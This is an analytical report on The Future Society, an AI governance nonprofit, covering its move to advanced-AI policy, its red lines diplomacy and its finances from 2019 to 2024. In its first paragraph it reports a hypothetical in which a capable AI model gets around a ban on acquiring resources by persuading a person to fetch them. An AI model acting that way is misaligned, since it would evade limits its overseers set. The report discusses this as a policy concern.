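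In the report, participants objected that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. They added that a capable model might get around a ban on acquiring resources by persuading a person to fetch them, and that governments could claim exemptions for national security. One of the more practical recommendations was for regulators to start by checking whether companies follow their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This avoids the argument over where to set limits, though companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them.

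TFS's diplomatic strategy also contains a tension. TFS wants to work mainly with middle powers, countries less powerful than the United States and China, but the London participants saw coordination between those two countries as a prerequisite for red lines on loss of control. Middle powers might get a treaty on child safety or autonomous weapons started without American or Chinese participation. It is hard to see how they could restrain the most advanced AI models, which mostly come from American and Chinese companies.

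The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 supported both parts of this. The London Roundtable had been one of its official preparatory events, and TFS took part in the summit and its side events. One panel there discussed red lines with officials from the Brazilian and Swiss foreign ministries. TFS was not among the five other organisations and officials' offices on the panel. *The Talk* (2026), a daily bulletin from the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS, reports agreement that red lines should be measurable and adaptable and that work through the UN should continue, even if a single global treaty "remains distant". The two middle powers showed friendly interest but made no commitment.

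The summit as a whole was moving away from AI safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the global agenda shifting towards adoption and economic development instead. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global bodies. A binding agreement on red lines would need such a body. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Call's deadline, no agreement appeared close.

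## How priorities and funding changed from 2022 to 2026

In 2021, TFS was helping Rwanda write a national AI policy, working on responsible AI with the French bank Société Générale and its 16 African branches, and studying AI responses to the pandemic. By the end of 2024, it had given up most of this work, and its reserves had grown from less than three months' spending in 2021 to almost two years' spending.

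### From development to advanced AI

*Nicolas Miailhe*, a 2022 OECD conference biography, lists TFS's three themes as global AI governance, AI and the rule of law, and "Responsible AI for Development". *TFS*, a profile on the careers website Impactpool, lists the themes as of 2023, with European AI governance in place of development. It adds that TFS was now focusing on the research and development of advanced AI systems. TFS had announced a "strategic refocus" in about May 2022, judging by the image dates in its index of posts.

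According to InfluenceWatch, TFS expected companies, rather than universities or governments, to make most of the progress in advanced AI because the research had become so expensive. TFS also thought that as these companies' systems became more capable, their misuse and their effects on society became harder to predict. It therefore wanted to deal with risks during development, before the systems could cause large-scale incidents.

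This is a good argument for working on advanced AI, but not for stopping work on development. TFS more likely stopped that work because it was a small organization. It spent about $1.1 million in 2022, which is little for work across three continents.

TFS also promised a renewed focus on American federal and state policy in 2023, and it followed through, at least in what it produced. It answered requests for comment from the White House science office, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and NIST, the US standards agency. It held that year's Athens Roundtable in Washington, and by March 2024 it had joined NIST's AI safety consortium. The heading for this work has since changed, probably from "U.S. AI Governance", which appears in one version of TFS's website menu, to "AI Security Policy", which appears in the menu on its press page.

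In 2024 TFS concentrated on putting the EU AI Act into practice and on the Paris summit. Its tax return for that year lists $602,370 for global AI governance, which covers the Paris consultation and the Athens Roundtable. That was 46% of its programme spending.

### Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia

The national strategy work began before the refocus and continued for a while after it. TFS held a stakeholder workshop for Rwanda's policy in early 2021 and consultation workshops for Ghana and Tunisia in 2022. The Ghana workshop was in August, about three months after TFS announced the refocus.

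In Ghana, The Future Society (TFS) worked with the communications ministry, Smart Africa (an alliance of African governments) and FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by the German development agency GIZ. According to TFS, the policies were meant to encourage responsible adoption of AI for "sustainable and inclusive growth". GIZ probably paid for the work, since development agencies fund this kind of technical help.

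TFS's tax returns list fees for services but don't name the clients, so they don't show who paid in Rwanda or Tunisia. The sums seem to have been small. TFS earned about $320,000 from all its paid services in 2021 and 2022 combined, so the three countries and the bank can't have paid more than that in fees, though some of the money may have come as grants.

Rwanda's cabinet approved the country's AI policy in spring 2023, and TFS announced it in a post. The index has no similar post for Ghana or Tunisia, though either government could have adopted a strategy later without TFS announcing it.

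Rwanda is probably the best example of TFS influencing a government. TFS had an official role in preparing the policy, which the cabinet then adopted. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between TFS's comments and a UN resolution, but it doesn't show how much of the policy TFS wrote or how much Rwanda has carried out.

So TFS moved away from the work where its influence was easiest to demonstrate. That may still have been the right decision. Rwandan policy has almost no effect on the American and Chinese companies that build the most advanced models. If those models are the main danger, a small chance of changing EU law could be worth more than a good chance of changing Rwandan policy.

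### Red lines, incidents and middle powers

The Future Society's international work now has three parts: red lines, cross-border handling of AI incidents, and help for governments, mainly middle powers, that want rules for powerful AI. The organization argues that because the risks are "inherently transnational", countries need to set limits, detect threats and respond to them together.

TFS's work on incidents is its least politically ambitious, and perhaps the most likely to succeed, because governments can warn each other that something has gone wrong without first agreeing on what to ban. In March 2026, TFS urged Canada, a middle power, to prepare for AI emergencies as Canada had for other new threats. In May, it published a report on the infrastructure these warnings would need.

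Advising a middle power on its AI rules is similar to advising Ghana, but the purpose has mainly changed from adopting AI responsibly to spreading what TFS calls "safety-first standards". TFS took up Africa again in August 2026, in a policy brief about AI-enabled weapons there and how to verify that users comply with the rules.

TFS's priorities now include AI sovereignty for Europe, which was not among its 2023 themes. Sovereignty here means depending less on foreign AI and computing power. *Yohann Ralle*, an OECD biography of TFS's director of European AI governance, describes him as leading TFS's work on Europe's "AI sovereignty and safety agenda". Ralle previously helped lead France's national AI strategy, which mobilised more than €1.2 billion of public investment. Since April 2026, TFS has published work on European frontier AI, computing capacity and "gigafactories", the very large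 computing centres that the EU wants to build.

The biography connects the two halves of this agenda by saying that AI safety requires institutional and technological capacity. This is partly right, because a regulator without its own computing power will struggle to test the models it regulates. But companies will use much of the new capacity to build AI, so this part of TFS's work is closer to industrial policy than to the controls on developers it proposed in 2023.

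### Plans and dropped projects

TFS has mostly followed through on plans it could carry out alone. After announcing a focus on advanced AI, it published its scheme for general-purpose models and a blueprint for the European AI Office in autumn 2023, and devoted that year's Roundtable to foundation models. In November 2024 it promised to present the full findings of the Paris consultation at the Roundtable on 9 December. The final report came out before the summit.

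The plans for 2025 are harder to check because TFS's New Year message, described as a look at "what's ahead for AI governance in 2025", sounds more like a forecast than a list of commitments, and no review of 2025 followed. In spring 2025 TFS surveyed 44 civil society organisations about ten possible ways of governing AI, which may have influenced its decision to begin a series on red lines in July. The red lines campaign has a deadline specific enough to check, but meeting it depends on governments.

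Several lines of work have disappeared from TFS's posts:

- using AI to detect modern slavery in company reports, last mentioned in a post about an award in March 2022;
- pandemic response, last mentioned in November 2021;
- AI in African banking and healthcare, both from 2021;
- national AI strategies in Africa, which ended with the Rwandan approval in 2023;
- AI in courts and legal practice, which ended with a protocol for electronic evidence in October 2023.

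Some of these projects had probably just finished, and demand for pandemic work was bound to fall. Most had become inactive before May 2022 or soon after, so the refocus partly confirmed that TFS was already narrowing its work. TFS also seemed to have stopped consulting the public after its AI Civic Forum in 2020, until France gave it a reason to resume in 2024.

The rule of law is the clearest example of a priority that TFS dropped without comment. It was one of TFS's three themes in 2022 and 2023. It is no longer a heading in the website menu, and no post title in the index announces that TFS dropped it. The term now appears mainly in the full name of the Athens Roundtable.

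### Income, spending and reserves

The table gives the totals from TFS's Form 990s, as Siviq reproduces them. The last column is net assets divided by average monthly spending in the same year.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Months of spending in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $469,326 | $511,683 | −$11,929 | None |
| 2020 | $996,245 | $847,713 | $126,216 | 2 |
| 2021 | $755,388 | $725,188 | $156,416 | 3 |
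| 2022 | $2,090,712 | $1,075,832 | $1,171,296 | 13 |
| 2023 | $2,173,381 | $1,193,671 | $2,151,982 | 22 |
| 2024 | $3,406,697 | $1,927,009 | $3,630,507 | 23 |

The latest tax return that Siviq lists is for 2024. InfluenceWatch gives two totals for 2020 that differ by about $45,000, and the lower one may come from a return that TFS later amended.

TFS used to rely largely on fees. In 2019 it earned $313,199 from paid services, or 67% of its revenue. This fits older descriptions of TFS. The accounting and consulting firm EY lists "consulting services" among TFS's work, and an early profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs website, describes TFS as offering advice on how to benefit from AI while limiting its risks.

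Fees fell to about 6% of revenue in 2020, rose to 16% in 2021, and fell to 10% ($201,124) in 2022. In 2024 they were $40,000, or 1% of revenue. TFS earned more than twice that amount from its savings and investments that year, and received $3,263,719, nearly all the rest of its income, from gifts and grants.

From 2022 to 2024 TFS took in $7.7 million and spent $4.2 million, or 55% of it. At the end of 2024 its reserve would have covered about 23 months at that year's rate of spending. Nonprofits commonly aim for three to six months. TFS has some reason to hold more, since grants arrive irregularly and an organisation that loses its funding also loses staff who are hard to replace. The reserve would also run out sooner if TFS keeps growing, as its spending rose by 61% in 2024. Still, for a donor choosing between TFS and a poorer organisation, it matters that a new gift to TFS might go unspent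 for a while.

Most of TFS's spending went on staff. Its return lists only $564,382 in salaries and benefits, but TFS paid another $741,614 to Remote and Deel, companies that legally employ staff for clients in countries where the client has no office. Together these sums make up about two-thirds of TFS's expenses. The return lists seven employees and, separately, eleven people working outside the United States, so TFS had perhaps 18 staff if the two groups don't overlap. Moës received $170,430 in pay and benefits. Miailhe, still on the board as president, received $19,000.

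A staff departure may also help explain why the African work ended. Judging by the staff list, Yolanda Lannquist, who helped organise the Ghana workshop and later directed global AI governance, left in October 2024.

### The known funders

InfluenceWatch names five funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $250,000 in 2022. In 2021, TFS disclosed grants of €101,592 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €74,075 from the Minderoo Foundation, according to a website that republishes the EU's register of lobbyists. InfluenceWatch also lists the Mozilla Foundation and the Jain Family Institute, without amounts or dates.

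These donors account for a small part of the money. The McGovern grant was about 13% of TFS's non-fee income in 2022, leaving more than $1.6 million from other sources. The amounts in the two European disclosures total roughly 29% of gifts and grants in 2021. InfluenceWatch compiled its profile in October 2023, before TFS's best year for funding, and the public version of the 2024 return does not name the donors who gave the $3.3 million.

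The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages accounts for wealthy people and companies, who recommend where their money should go. Readers therefore can't tell from its name on a grant who wanted to support TFS.

### Did the money or the priorities come first?

Funders may have shaped TFS's priorities. Revenue nearly tripled in 2022, the year of the refocus, and TFS then gave up much of the work that clients had paid for. Minderoo, the Australian foundation behind the anti-slavery group Walk Free, supported TFS during its work on modern slavery. If the grant paid for that project, the funder's interests explain why TFS did the work and why it later stopped.

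TFS also appears to depend on a small number of donors. In 2024 it raised $3.3 million while spending only $63,312 on fundraising and hiring no professional fundraisers. Raising that much from many small donors would probably have cost far more. Any large donor could influence TFS simply because it would be hard to replace.

But TFS was interested in advanced AI before it received the money. In 2018 it took part in a conference session on "solving the AI race". In early 2020 Moës appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast to discuss why current AI policy mattered in the long term. TFS was then a small organisation with almost no reserves, and it had earned most of its income the year before from clients. The refocus seems to have given an existing interest higher priority rather than introduced a new idea from a donor.

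TFS could also influence its funders. Mac Donald's *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (2023) introduces him as an adviser to philanthropies, governments and multinationals. An adviser to foundations can help them decide to fund AI governance, and can then apply for that funding.

Gifts and grants replaced fees as TFS's main income in 2020, two years before the refocus, and TFS kept working on the pandemic, modern slavery and national strategies. This counts against the simplest version of the funder theory, that relying on donors was enough to push TFS towards advanced AI. The 57% rise in revenue in 2024 better fits the opposite theory, that the new focus attracted funding, because TFS had by then been advertising that focus for at least a year. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also made it much easier to raise money for AI governance, whatever an organisation's exact priorities.

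TFS is now in a better position to refuse a funder. At the end of 2024 it held no donor-restricted money, down from $93,548 a year earlier, and it could have kept spending at the same rate until about November 2026 without another gift. It had no such freedom when it chose its new direction in 2022, because its reserves would have lasted about three months at the previous year's rate of spending. The 2022 return gives only a yearly total for gifts, so it doesn't show whether the large ones arrived before or after May.
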